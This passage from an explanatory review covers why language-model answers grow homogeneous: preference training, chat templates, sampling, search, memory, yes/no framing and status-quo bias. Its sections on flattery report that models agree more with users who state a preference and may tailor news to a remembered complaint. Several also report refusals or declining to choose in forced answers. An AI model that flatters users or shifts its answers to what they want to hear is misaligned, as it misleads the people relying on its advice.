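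In other cases, training on the majority's preferences harms a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose raters mostly come from high-income families. Most of them prefer other content to information on the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This harms the students who need the grant far more than it benefits the others.

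*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as a voting rule that favours consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement. It also notes that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous range of answers, and the answers people compare change during training.

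### How real training differs from the theory

The formula describes the end point of training, and developers usually stop well before reaching it. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot requests with a reward model. Two ordinary algorithms reduced the average number of distinct answers per test prompt from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, changes smaller than the standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity measured by embeddings fell more clearly, from 0.220 to about 0.19. Both declines are far smaller than the near-total collapse that the formula can imply when β is small. The researchers also tested MARA, a correction to the reward that gives all good answers equal probability in the target distribution.

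The theory also assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to each request independently. A real model uses the same parameters for all requests, so learning to answer one can change its answers to others. As a result, the model could give a narrow range of answers even to requests for which raters never compared answers, or it could fail to fit the target exactly.

Fortier and colleagues argue that the reference model may already be narrow before any reward is applied. In the stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini collected, Zephyr's text was 24.9% less surprising to an unrelated base model after SFT than before it, and 24.0% less surprising after DPO than before SFT. By that measure, preference training did not add to the change, though the measure captures how predictable the wording is rather than how varied the ideas are. SFT does not always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning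 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that it can leave answers either less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

When SFT narrows the answers, preference training starts from the narrower distribution. The derivation of γ does not show this because it uses one model both to measure familiarity and to set the penalty, whereas the penalty is usually measured against the model after SFT. If SFT has moved three equally good answers from 50%, 30% and 20% to 70%, 20% and 10%, while what raters find familiar still follows the base model, then with α twice β, as in the earlier example, the solution is about 89%, 9% and 2%. Without the narrowing from SFT, it would be 78%, 17% and 5%.

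## What the deployed product changes, and how answers differ between users

People usually use a model through a product such as a chat app, which adds text around their question and chooses the sampling settings. The product may also let the model reason, search the web or read notes from earlier chats before it answers. Each of these steps can make answers more or less varied. Many measurements of homogeneity don't capture these effects because researchers usually send requests through an API, which lets software use a model directly.

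### The chat template and the system prompt

Before a question reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. SFT examples usually have the same format, so the template may cue the habits a model learned from them. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Price of Format* by giving five small open models the same instructions with and without the template. The bare instruction produced more varied output in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama 3 8B continued short everyday stories, for example, the average embedding distance between its continuations was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even the plain labels "user" and "assistant" reduced it.

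The bare instruction also lowered quality. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and then left it out at test time. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%, and a reward model scored the templated answers to general questions higher. A second copy, trained without a template, did slightly better than the first on both tests. Its answers to factual questions were much more varied than the templated model's (0.72 against 0.50), but its story continuations were only slightly more varied (0.40 against 0.36). The template, which users of a chat product cannot remove, therefore seems to work mainly as a cue, much like the assistant-style opening that made the base models' metaphors less varied in Fortier and colleagues' experiment.

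Most products also include a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer. Its effect on variety is harder to isolate because outsiders cannot change it while keeping the rest of the product the same. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compares answers to 50 health questions from the same model versions in ChatGPT and through the API. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT was much more likely than the API to invite the user to continue, mainly by asking for more information. With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT's answers were longer and harder to read. When both used web search, they cited about the same number of pages, but often different ones. These comparisons show that the product changes the answers, but not which part of it is responsible or whether different users' answers become more alike.

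### Sampling settings and hidden reasoning

Parikh repeated the one-word census at a requested temperature of 0, which should make a model give nearly the same answer every time. On 47 of the 105 routes (a route is a model as served through a particular provider), the answers varied as much as before. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onward. If a study reports a temperature for one of these models, the setting may have had no effect.

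On the other 58 routes, the lower temperature removed many unusual answers. WizardLM-2, one of the more unusual models in the original census, fell from 3.04 bits of surprisal to 0.94, the lowest score in the repeat. The gap between DeepSeek V3.2 and its more conventional predecessor V3-0324 shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55, so about two thirds of the original gap came from how widely the two models sampled, and the rest from differences in their most common answers. Raising the temperature adds variety, but Yun and colleagues found that it added much less when the chat template was present.

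Random sampling also means that two people who ask the same assistant the same question can get answers that differ in usefulness. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine models each answered 497 prompts five times at a temperature of 0.7. Scores estimated each response's value to a user with average tastes. Differences between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 25% of the variation in value. Another 24% came from some models being better suited to particular prompts, and only 7% from some models being better overall.

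Many assistants reason before they answer, and the user sees only a summary of that reasoning or none of it. Parikh could switch reasoning off for 25 models in the census, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. Their mean surprisal was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without it, so an average answer given with reasoning was about 1.5 times as likely among the other models. Reasoning may let a model consider several candidates and settle on the most typical one, but the census did not test this explanation. Removing the reasoning did not restore variety in Karouzos and colleagues' Olmo models, so reasoning cannot be the only cause of the narrowing.

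### Web search

Search gives a model material beyond what it learned in training. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how much search adds to the variety of factual claims. They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and from OpenAI, whose models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. They asked each model about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War, using the same 200 prompt wordings for every topic, and collected 1.7 million responses.

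A language model then split the responses, three sentences at a time, into 70 million claims. Another model compared each claim with the six most similar ones and grouped two claims if each implied the other. This method can separate contradictory sentences that embeddings rate as similar. For example, a sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with one that denies it. Wright and colleagues calculated an effective number of claims from the group sizes, using the same formula as the effective number of answers. Small samples miss rare claims, so the team trimmed the models' samples until each captured about the same estimated share of what its model would say on the topic.

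For comparison, the team extracted claims from up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. The search results contained 3,110 effective claims on average, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied model. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less diverse than search, but the University of Copenhagen's announcement of the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied. The true gap may be larger than either figure, because the trimmed samples covered the models' claims more completely than the search results covered the claims available on the web.

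The comparison describes what a whole population might see, since no one person reads 40 pages on a topic or asks about it in 200 ways. It also counts false and unimportant claims. Wright and colleagues did not measure accuracy or relevance, though they acknowledge that diversity needs to be considered alongside both. In a check of their grouping, about 14% of the claims left ungrouped belonged in an existing group, which would inflate the counts.

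When the models received passages from the search results, their effective number of claims rose by about 657, from a baseline of 940. The increase might be smaller in a real product, because the experiment shuffled the relevant passages to vary the model's input, whereas a search tool may give many users the same top results.

Larger models gave less diverse answers. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones produced about 219 more effective claims and large ones about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same claims, but they did not test this.

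Newer models made more varied claims in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps at Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This seems to conflict with Patel and colleagues' finding that models are becoming more alike and Qiu and colleagues' finding that newer models repeat themselves more. The choice of measure explains at least part of the conflict. When Wright and colleagues scored the responses in their study by average cosine similarity, most of the improvement over time disappeared, along with the effects of size and retrieval. Newer models may write essays that are similar overall but contain a wider range of details. Longer answers could contribute, since they have room for more rare facts.

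Retrieval helped more with general topics and topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than with topics about the other countries. Across countries, the gain had a correlation of 0.73 with the diversity of the search results, which the researchers collected from the US region. The models' claims also matched English Wikipedia better than local-language Wikipedia. This difference was statistically significant for five of the eight countries compared, and none showed a significant difference in the other direction. The researchers asked their questions only in English, so the study does not show how the models would answer a question about a Korean topic asked in Korean.

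### Search results that AI has written

The benefit of search depends on what is on the web. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what could happen when a model retrieves pages based on its own earlier answers. Both work at Graphite, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises businesses on how to appear in AI search results.

The simulations started with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round, a model answered a question ten times using the available pages. A model then turned some of the answers into articles, which became available in the next round. The researchers ran 1,528 simulations with 1,019 questions, and 79.6% ended with the model giving essentially the same response every time.

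Graphite's own report on the work, *AI Search Collapse*, gives the example of a question about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At first, some names appeared in every answer, some in half and some in only two out of ten. After five rounds, each name appeared either in all the answers or in none. xQc rose from 50% of answers to 100%, while Ninja, who had appeared often, dropped out. Repeating the simulation left different names, so chance differences in the early answers had become permanent. The models also cited articles based on their own answers more than other pages of similar quality. When the researchers added no such articles, the answers did not collapse.

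The 79.6% figure is not a forecast for real search engines. Two of the three simulation designs forced the model to read its own articles, and none added new writing by people or other models. Axios notes in *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* that the study does not prove AI search is already collapsing. However, the AI-written pages that could feed such a loop do exist. An AI-text detector classified 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for Graphite's questions in January 2026 as wholly or partly AI-written, and 42.7% in June. But Graphite also found that the AI-written share of new articles has stayed at about half since early 2025, as Axios reports in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Outside Graphite, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) similarly warn in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* that search-based systems could quietly come to rely on synthetic evidence.

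### Memory

An assistant with memory saves information from a user's past chats and adds whatever seems relevant to new requests. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the variety of answers one user gets. They took preferences people had expressed in real chatbot conversations and wrote 1,000 questions about the same kind of choice in a different setting. For example, if a user had preferred Python for small cloud programs, the new question might ask for a programming language for a different task.

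Six models answered each question ten times with each of five memory systems, and another model grouped the answers that would be equivalent for the user. Adding memory reduced the number of different answers by 25% on average and their entropy by 34%. The share of questions that got the same answer all ten times rose from about 6% to 34%. GPT-6 Sol was the most affected. With the memory system that narrowed answers most, its entropy fell from 1.46 bits to 0.67, equivalent to going from about 2.8 equally likely answers to 1.6.

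Giving the models a user's entire chat history had almost no effect on average. The loss therefore seems to come from extracting a few preferences and placing them next to the question, where they stand out more than they would in a long history. The loss was also smaller when the history contained more unrelated conversations. Raising the temperature above 1 did little to close the gap, and more reasoning effort tended to reduce variety slightly.

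Tan and colleagues used memory systems from published research, which may differ from those in commercial assistants. They also kept only questions that drew varied answers without memory, so the loss of variety on ordinary questions may be smaller. Some of the narrowing may also be what the user wants. Someone who prefers Python for one project may well prefer it for the next, and the researchers accept that this is open to debate.

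Memory can make each user's answers more repetitive while making different users' answers less alike. If two people each get Python half the time and Go the other half, and memory then gives one only Python and the other only Go, the overall mix stays the same but all the variety is now between users. *MemBubble* measured only the change within users.

### Answers to real users

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on differences between users. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and returned the answers. Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

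On all nine questions, real users got more varied recommendations than the API gave. When the question was about companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers but 35% of the answers users received, and Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%, respectively. Homogeneity measured through an API may therefore overstate how often people get the same recommendations.

The study cannot show how much of this variety came from personalisation. The chat products also differ from the API in their system prompts and other settings. Each user supplied only one answer per question, so differences between users include the random variation that a single user would have seen by asking again.

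Some of the extra variety was also harmful. On one medical multiple-choice question, the answers given to real users covered all four options, although only one was correct. Wang and colleagues then simulated users by placing real people's chat histories before 514 general-knowledge questions, whose answers should not depend on an unrelated earlier conversation. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten runs without a history.

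### Circumstances, stereotypes and flattery

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether an answer reflects a user's circumstances or a stereotype. The researchers asked six models four questions about quitting smoking, each time with one of twelve self-descriptions, such as a 16-year-old student or a 40-year-old lung specialist.

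Every model mentioned prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.5 mentioned them in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of those to middle-aged and retired people. Part of this difference is justified, because US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents. But the official US review found too little evidence to judge treatment at that age, not evidence that it does harm. An assistant could tell a teenager that the medicines exist and explain why a doctor might not prescribe them.

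Five of the six models gave people who described themselves as experts fewer basic facts than they gave novices. The difference was largest in Claude Sonnet, which gave experts an average of 2.7 of seven facts and novices 4.2. A lung specialist may not need the full list, but the model cannot check that the user is a specialist and may leave out something useful. The self-descriptions also differed in smoking history and occupation, so Yousefi and colleagues do not attribute the results to age or expertise alone.

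The team then added a system prompt that required the same core facts for everyone. This narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 percentage points, but the total number of facts rose in some models and fell in others, by varying amounts. The prompt also forbade leaving out drug names because of a user's apparent age, so it may have removed some appropriate caution. It made an exception for pregnancy, when the recommended treatment differs. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that any such minimum set of facts should take age into account.

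Sycophancy can also make answers differ between users. Tan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a user complains about immigration and later asks for local news. An assistant that remembers the complaint might keep suggesting negative stories about foreigners.

Comparing wording is not enough to measure this kind of adaptation. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT answered eight political questions for a Republican and a Democratic user, whose views it learned either from memory or from custom instructions. With memory, the two users' answers shared 24% of their distinct words on average. The Republican user's answers with memory shared 23% with the same user's answers under custom instructions. Word overlap therefore could not distinguish a change of political position from ordinary variation in phrasing. A better test would identify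 the position each answer takes and repeat each question several times.

### What only the companies can measure

Outsiders often cannot tell why two accounts get different answers. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) ran its prompts in three accounts and noticed that GPT-4o rated Vladimir Putin lower in one than in the other two. Such patterns seemed to last a few days and then change. The paper guessed that OpenAI was testing different models or system prompts on different accounts, but had no way to check.

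A company could separate the causes by sending the same question several times from each of many accounts, with memory on and off. Differences between repeated answers in one account would show the random variation. Differences between accounts with memory off would show the effect of product tests and other account settings, and the change after turning memory on would show the effect of personalisation. The company could then check which saved facts the model had used and whether they were relevant to the question.

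Volunteers can supply only part of this. Wang and colleagues limited their survey to 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer ones, and the volunteers' answers did not include the saved notes behind them. The researchers ask companies to explain how personalisation works and to share anonymised or realistic synthetic user profiles. They also cite *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's 2024 study of how ChatGPT's answers vary with the user's name. There is little public data on the effects of other details an assistant may have about a user.

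## What happens when a question is put as yes or no, or as one of two options

People often ask an assistant about a decision they have already narrowed down. Someone unhappy at work may ask "Should I quit?" instead of asking what to do. Binary framing means putting a question as yes or no, or as a choice between two named options. It limits the answers a model can give and can make the answer depend on which option the user happened to mention.

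### How two options narrow the answers

If someone unhappy in their job asks what they should do, sensible replies include asking for a transfer, cutting hours and finding another job before leaving. "Should I quit? Answer yes or no" excludes all of these, along with "it depends on your savings". A choice between two named jobs excludes "neither" and "both". With only two answers available, the effective number of answers can't exceed two.

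When a question allows only two answers, the number of different answers users receive can easily fall to one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. At a temperature of 1, about 60 of every 100 users get "yes", and two random users get the same answer 52% of the time. If the software always picks the more likely word, all 100 users get "yes". In a longer reply, the model could have said that the decision was close, but a one-word answer doesn't show this.

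Some models turn a slight leaning into a nearly uniform answer even at a temperature of 1. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the two possible courses of action in a set of moral dilemmas. The difference between the ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1, is the model's stance θ. Leaving aside the effects of wording, Huang relates the stance to the probability of choosing the first course by

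p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ/s))

A small s means the model's choices switch abruptly as its stance crosses zero. The fitted values of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. At a stance of 0.1, a model would choose the first course 97% of the time if its s were 0.03 and 53% of the time if its s were 0.95.

### Separating a preference from a pull towards "yes"

Suppose a model says "yes" 80% of the time when people ask whether X is the better choice. It may prefer X, or it may tend to say "yes" to anything. Asking whether Y, the other option, is better helps to distinguish the two. A model that preferred X and had no bias towards "yes" or "no" would say "yes" to Y only 20% of the time. If it says "yes" to Y 40% of the time, it is biased towards "yes".

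A simple model estimates both effects using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes":

log-odds of "yes" to X = b + d

log-odds of "yes" to Y = b − d

Here b is the pull towards "yes" and d is the preference for X. The log-odds are 1.39 for 80% and −0.41 for 40%. Half their sum gives b = 0.49, and half their difference gives d = 0.90. Without the pull, the model would answer "yes" to X about 71% of the time and to Y about 29%. Without the preference, it would answer "yes" to either about 62% of the time.

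The calculation assumes that the pull is equally strong in both questions and that exactly one option can be right. If the questions are whether X would be a good choice and whether Y would be, a person can consistently say "yes" to both, and the calculation would wrongly count that opinion as a bias.

The same pull has much less effect when the preference is strong. If d were 4 instead of 0.90, the model would say "yes" to X 99% of the time and to Y 3% of the time, almost as if there were no pull. In the dilemmas, Huang likewise found that opposite wordings produced different decisions mainly when a model's stance was close to neutral. A test made up of easy questions could therefore miss a bias that matters in close decisions, which are often the ones people want advice on.

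### Moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. They worded questions in two ways, with "yes" meaning one course of action in one version and the opposite in the other. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate needs help. It is inconsistent to answer "no" both to leaving the call and to staying on it.

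People's decisions differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings. The four models' decisions differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points, mostly because the models were biased towards answering "no".

The models also had a bias towards inaction. When helping others required action, both people and models chose to help about half the time. When helping meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a disliked job that benefits many people, people still chose to help about half the time, but the models did so 99.25% of the time on average.

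These two biases affect response diversity differently. A bias towards inaction gives nearly everyone with the same dilemma the same advice. A pull towards "no" steers people who ask "Should I leave?" towards staying and people who ask "Should I stay?" towards leaving. The advice would look varied across all users, but the variety would come from how they worded the question, not from their circumstances.

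Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in models' answers to everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. People did not show either bias in these dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The researchers also compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that the biases probably came from training the models to be chatbots.

Huang's tests of newer models show that the pull towards "no" is not universal. A model that answers "no" may be favouring the verdict, the word itself or its position in the list of permitted answers. Huang separated these three pulls by reversing the question, changing the order of the answers and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Each pull ranges from −1 to 1. The 80% and 40% in the worked example correspond to a pull of 0.2, because the model favours X 80% of the time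 in one wording and 60% in the other.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall pull, −0.91 towards "no". The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and the position of the answer for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the yes–no questions, at −0.08, but when letters replaced the words, it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall pull by 0.70 but left Luna's unchanged. The size and direction of the bias depend on the model, so no single correction would work for all of them.

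### "Right?" and "maybe?"

Users often reveal which answer they hope for. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested how this affects 106 models on 20 personal decisions. Ten were matters of taste, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and ten were more consequential, such as which job to take or whether to rent or buy a home. Parikh asked about both options in every decision and told the models to reply with only "Yes" or "No". Each question had three versions, with one worded neutrally, one ending in "right?" and one ending in "maybe?".

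The table gives the average share of "yes" answers for three ways of putting the question.

| Wording | Neutral | "Right?" | "Maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

A model that always chose one of the two options, with no bias towards either word, would say "yes" to half of the neutral questions. The 31% in the second row means that models often said "no" to both names, which may have been a way of declining to choose. The 71% in the third row means that they often said "yes" to both. Models can therefore express "neither" or "both" across two separate questions, although the permitted answers include only "yes" and "no", but a user who asks only one of the questions can't see this.

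A "no" can also be a refusal. In a sample of replies longer than one word, a human coder read 24 of the 47 that began with "no" as refusals or as "it depends".

The neutral answers varied widely between models. In the first wording, GPT-3.5 Turbo said "yes" 91% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the strongest pull towards "no" in Huang's tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave nearly everyone the same word, but its "yes" endorsed whichever option the user had named, so users who began with different preferences would have kept them.

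In all three wordings, nearly every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". The average gap was 21 to 30 points. Part of the gap may arise because a model can take the "maybe?" version to mean only that Luna has some chance of being the better name, and it could agree with that for both names. This explanation works less well for "I should go with Luna, maybe?", where the gap was smallest but still present in 103 models.

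In the first wording, older models tended to agree slightly more when the user added "right?" than when the question was neutral, and newer ones agreed less. The tag raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Part of the older models' increase came from a tendency to say the word "yes". When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, Phi-4's increase fell from 24 points to 6. The newer models still agreed less, and the average size of their drop did not differ clearly between decisions of taste and consequential ones.

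When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The newer models that resisted "right?" did not resist this, so they have not simply become better at ignoring what the user wants to hear. Two people with the same preference can therefore get opposite answers if one adds "right?" to the question and the other states the preference first.

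Parikh also tested four open models at successive stages of training. None of the base models showed a clear gap between "maybe?" and "right?", but all four did after post-training, with gaps of 10 to 28 points. This resembles Cheung and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning probably introduced the biases in moral advice. However, none of the open models learned to resist "right?", so the newer commercial models may have had training that the open ones lacked.

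### Factual questions asked in opposite ways

When a question has a correct answer, the answer should not change with the wording. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the well-known tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever a question proposes. Five models answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question might ask whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether it was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

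In English, the yes–no form made all five models reject the proposed answer more often. GPT-4o rejected it in 37% of 3,394 neutral questions and in 63% of the yes–no versions. The neutral questions always listed this answer first, so part of the increase could come from losing the advantage of being listed first.

Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the published counts do not support this. A consistent respondent who says "yes" to "Do you agree?" on 40% of questions should say "yes" to "Do you disagree?" on the other 60%, so the two shares should add up to 100%. In English they add up to 98% for GPT-4o and to between 120% and 130% for the other four models, so those four lean towards "yes". Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of neutral answers that had the opposite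 meaning. The counts do show that the models rejected the proposed answer more often in all the yes–no wordings, whether they had to say "yes" or "no" to reject it.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on legal, financial and medical questions. In one example, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the model must classify the legal problem. The questions include "Is this a courts question?", "Is this a consumer question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" The models answered 52% to 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Because half of the questions called for "yes", a model that always said "yes" would have scored 50%.

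The researchers also counted how often a model correctly answered every question that named the right category and every question that named one particular wrong category. The models did so in only 1.0% to 8.3% of cases. But each case contained at least 30 questions, and one wrong answer made the whole case count as a failure, so these figures greatly understate how often an answer stays consistent after a single change of wording. The negative questions are also awkward for people. Someone who replies "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" may mean either that the statement is wrong or that it is not a courts question.

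Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice questions measure the effect more clearly. When the question listed four categories without favouring any, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 70% and 90% when the question named the right category, and usually fell, to between 48% and 62%, when it named a wrong one. The models had to answer in a few tokens without reasoning first, so current assistants may do better.

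The effect also appears in longer answers. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,614 pairs of medical questions with opposite slants, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each question in about 150 words, using the same clinical trial summaries for both questions in a pair. Another model judged whether each answer described the medical outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment.

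Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, and answers to the positive and negative versions agreed 72.0% of the time. Switching to the negative version for one answer thus reduced agreement by about 4 points, while ordinary variation between samples caused nearly 24% of pairs to disagree. Embedding similarity fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so a study that relied on it could easily have missed the change in conclusions.

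The effect was larger when the user persisted over four turns, first asking about a treatment, then mentioning a friend's experience, asking for confirmation and finally announcing a decision. Agreement between paired conversations was 78.4% when both were positive and 70.7% when one was positive and the other negative. The questions came from templates, so they lacked much of the detail and confusion in real patients' messages.

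### Existing and new policies

An assistant's advice can also depend on which option is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested this with questions about policy. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their dilemmas, in which a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

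The researchers wrote 24 base scenarios by combining four topics, such as animal welfare and equality, with three user roles and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and described each plan once as new and once as existing. This gave 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 responses. A separate model labelled each response as advice to proceed, advice to backtrack or unclear, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

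The chatbots backed a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes the difference as a doubling. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, writes that the models were 7.5 times more likely to advise keeping things as they are, but that figure compares odds, not frequencies. The two averages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares similar scenarios with each other.

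Only 6.2% of the variation in the advice depended on which chatbot gave it, so a policymaker who consulted a second chatbot would probably have found the same preference for existing plans. The researchers found no strong sign of this preference in advice about recipes or home heating.

Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repeal has drawbacks of its own and a policy's existence suggests that somebody once thought it worthwhile. A gap of 36 points still seems large when the user has given no such reasons. In the wind turbine example, a simple tendency to answer "no" would also produce both answers, because the model would reject the pause and then reject its repeal. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would also need to ask whether to keep the pause.

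### Does a forced choice measure the assistant or the test?

Most of these experiments used a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the given options and may not qualify its answer. Users rarely demand a one-word answer, so the results may reflect the format more than the advice people get. Parikh acknowledges that a recent model might recognise a forced choice on a subjective question as a test and answer accordingly.

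There is good evidence that the format affects models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices. They conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements are not robust. Much of the pull Huang measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise came from the word "no" and its place in the list.

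Huang then removed the fixed answer format. The models read a dilemma and the two courses of action and stated their decision in their own words, and two other models independently identified the course chosen. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of more than 23,000 responses, and in those they always agreed on which course it was. A model's preferences in these free answers had a median correlation of 0.87 with its numerical ratings, and an equally high correlation with the preferences Huang calculated by averaging forced choices over opposite wordings.

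A forced choice can reveal a real preference if researchers ask the question both ways, but a single yes–no answer may not. Biases towards a word, a label or a position disappear in free answers because there are no set options to choose from. Huang's method still required a decision, so it does not show how often an assistant would decline to take sides in an ordinary conversation. It also presented the two courses of action neutrally, so it does not show how a leading question would affect a free answer.

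The medical study partly fills that gap, since the slant of the question changed the conclusions of some of the 150-word answers, although the effect was much smaller than in the one-word tests. The preference for existing policies also seems to persist without a forced choice, since the researchers needed a model to sort the chatbots' responses and allowed for unclear ones. The bias towards inaction in Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas resembles this preference and may persist for the same reason, but their yes–no questions can't confirm it. Parikh's one-word answers don't show how large the effects of "right?" and "maybe?" would be in ordinary advice, where an assistant can explain both options or ask what the user needs.

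Other biases may also persist when a model isn't limited to two options. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o was more biased than humans when judging people's competence from their faces. The bias appeared both when the model chose between two options and when it used a nine-point scale.

Outside the laboratory, developers use models to approve or reject content and to grade other models' work as pass or fail, and a yes–no bias affects those results. A one-word answer can also influence the rest of a conversation. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted either "Yes" or "No" as a model's reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a different question about chess. In 22 open models, the inserted word changed the probability of "yes" in the next answer, sometimes making the model more likely to repeat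 that word and sometimes less likely.

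## How assistants answer personal and ambiguous questions

Most of the yes-no experiments ruled out replies that an assistant can give in ordinary conversation. Someone who asks an assistant "Should I leave my job or stay?" may get a recommendation, a list of arguments for each side, a question about their circumstances, or an option they had not mentioned. Which of these the assistant gives affects how useful the reply is and how much answers differ between users.

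### Four replies to one question

Picking a side is quick and gives the user something to act on. But from one sentence, the assistant can't tell whether the user has savings, children or another offer. Unless it has those facts in memory, it is likely to give the same advice to everyone who sends that sentence.

An assistant that lists arguments for both options avoids recommending the wrong one, but the user still has to choose between them. Dhingra's survey suggests that two users would probably also get much the same list.

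When an assistant asks about a user's circumstances, the user has to send another message and give up some privacy. The assistant can ask everyone the same opening questions and give different answers only after people reply. A study that samples only first replies would therefore score it as very homogeneous, even if its later advice varied widely.

When a user asks whether to quit their job, suggesting a third option, such as a transfer or a job search before resigning, helps people who had not thought of it but wastes the time of those who have already ruled it out. It also doesn't guarantee variety, because an assistant that suggests a job search to everybody has only replaced one modal answer with another.

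Variety alone is a poor measure of whether the advice is good. Suppose leaving is better for 60% of the people who ask and staying is better for the other 40%.

| Assistant | Users who get the right advice | Chance that two users get the same advice |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "leave" | 60% | 100% |
| Says "leave" at random, 60% of the time | 52% | 52% |
| Asks first, then identifies the better choice 80% of the time | 80% | 51% |

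The assistant that asks is right far more often than the random one, but the two have almost the same spread of answers, so counting answers alone would show almost no difference between them.

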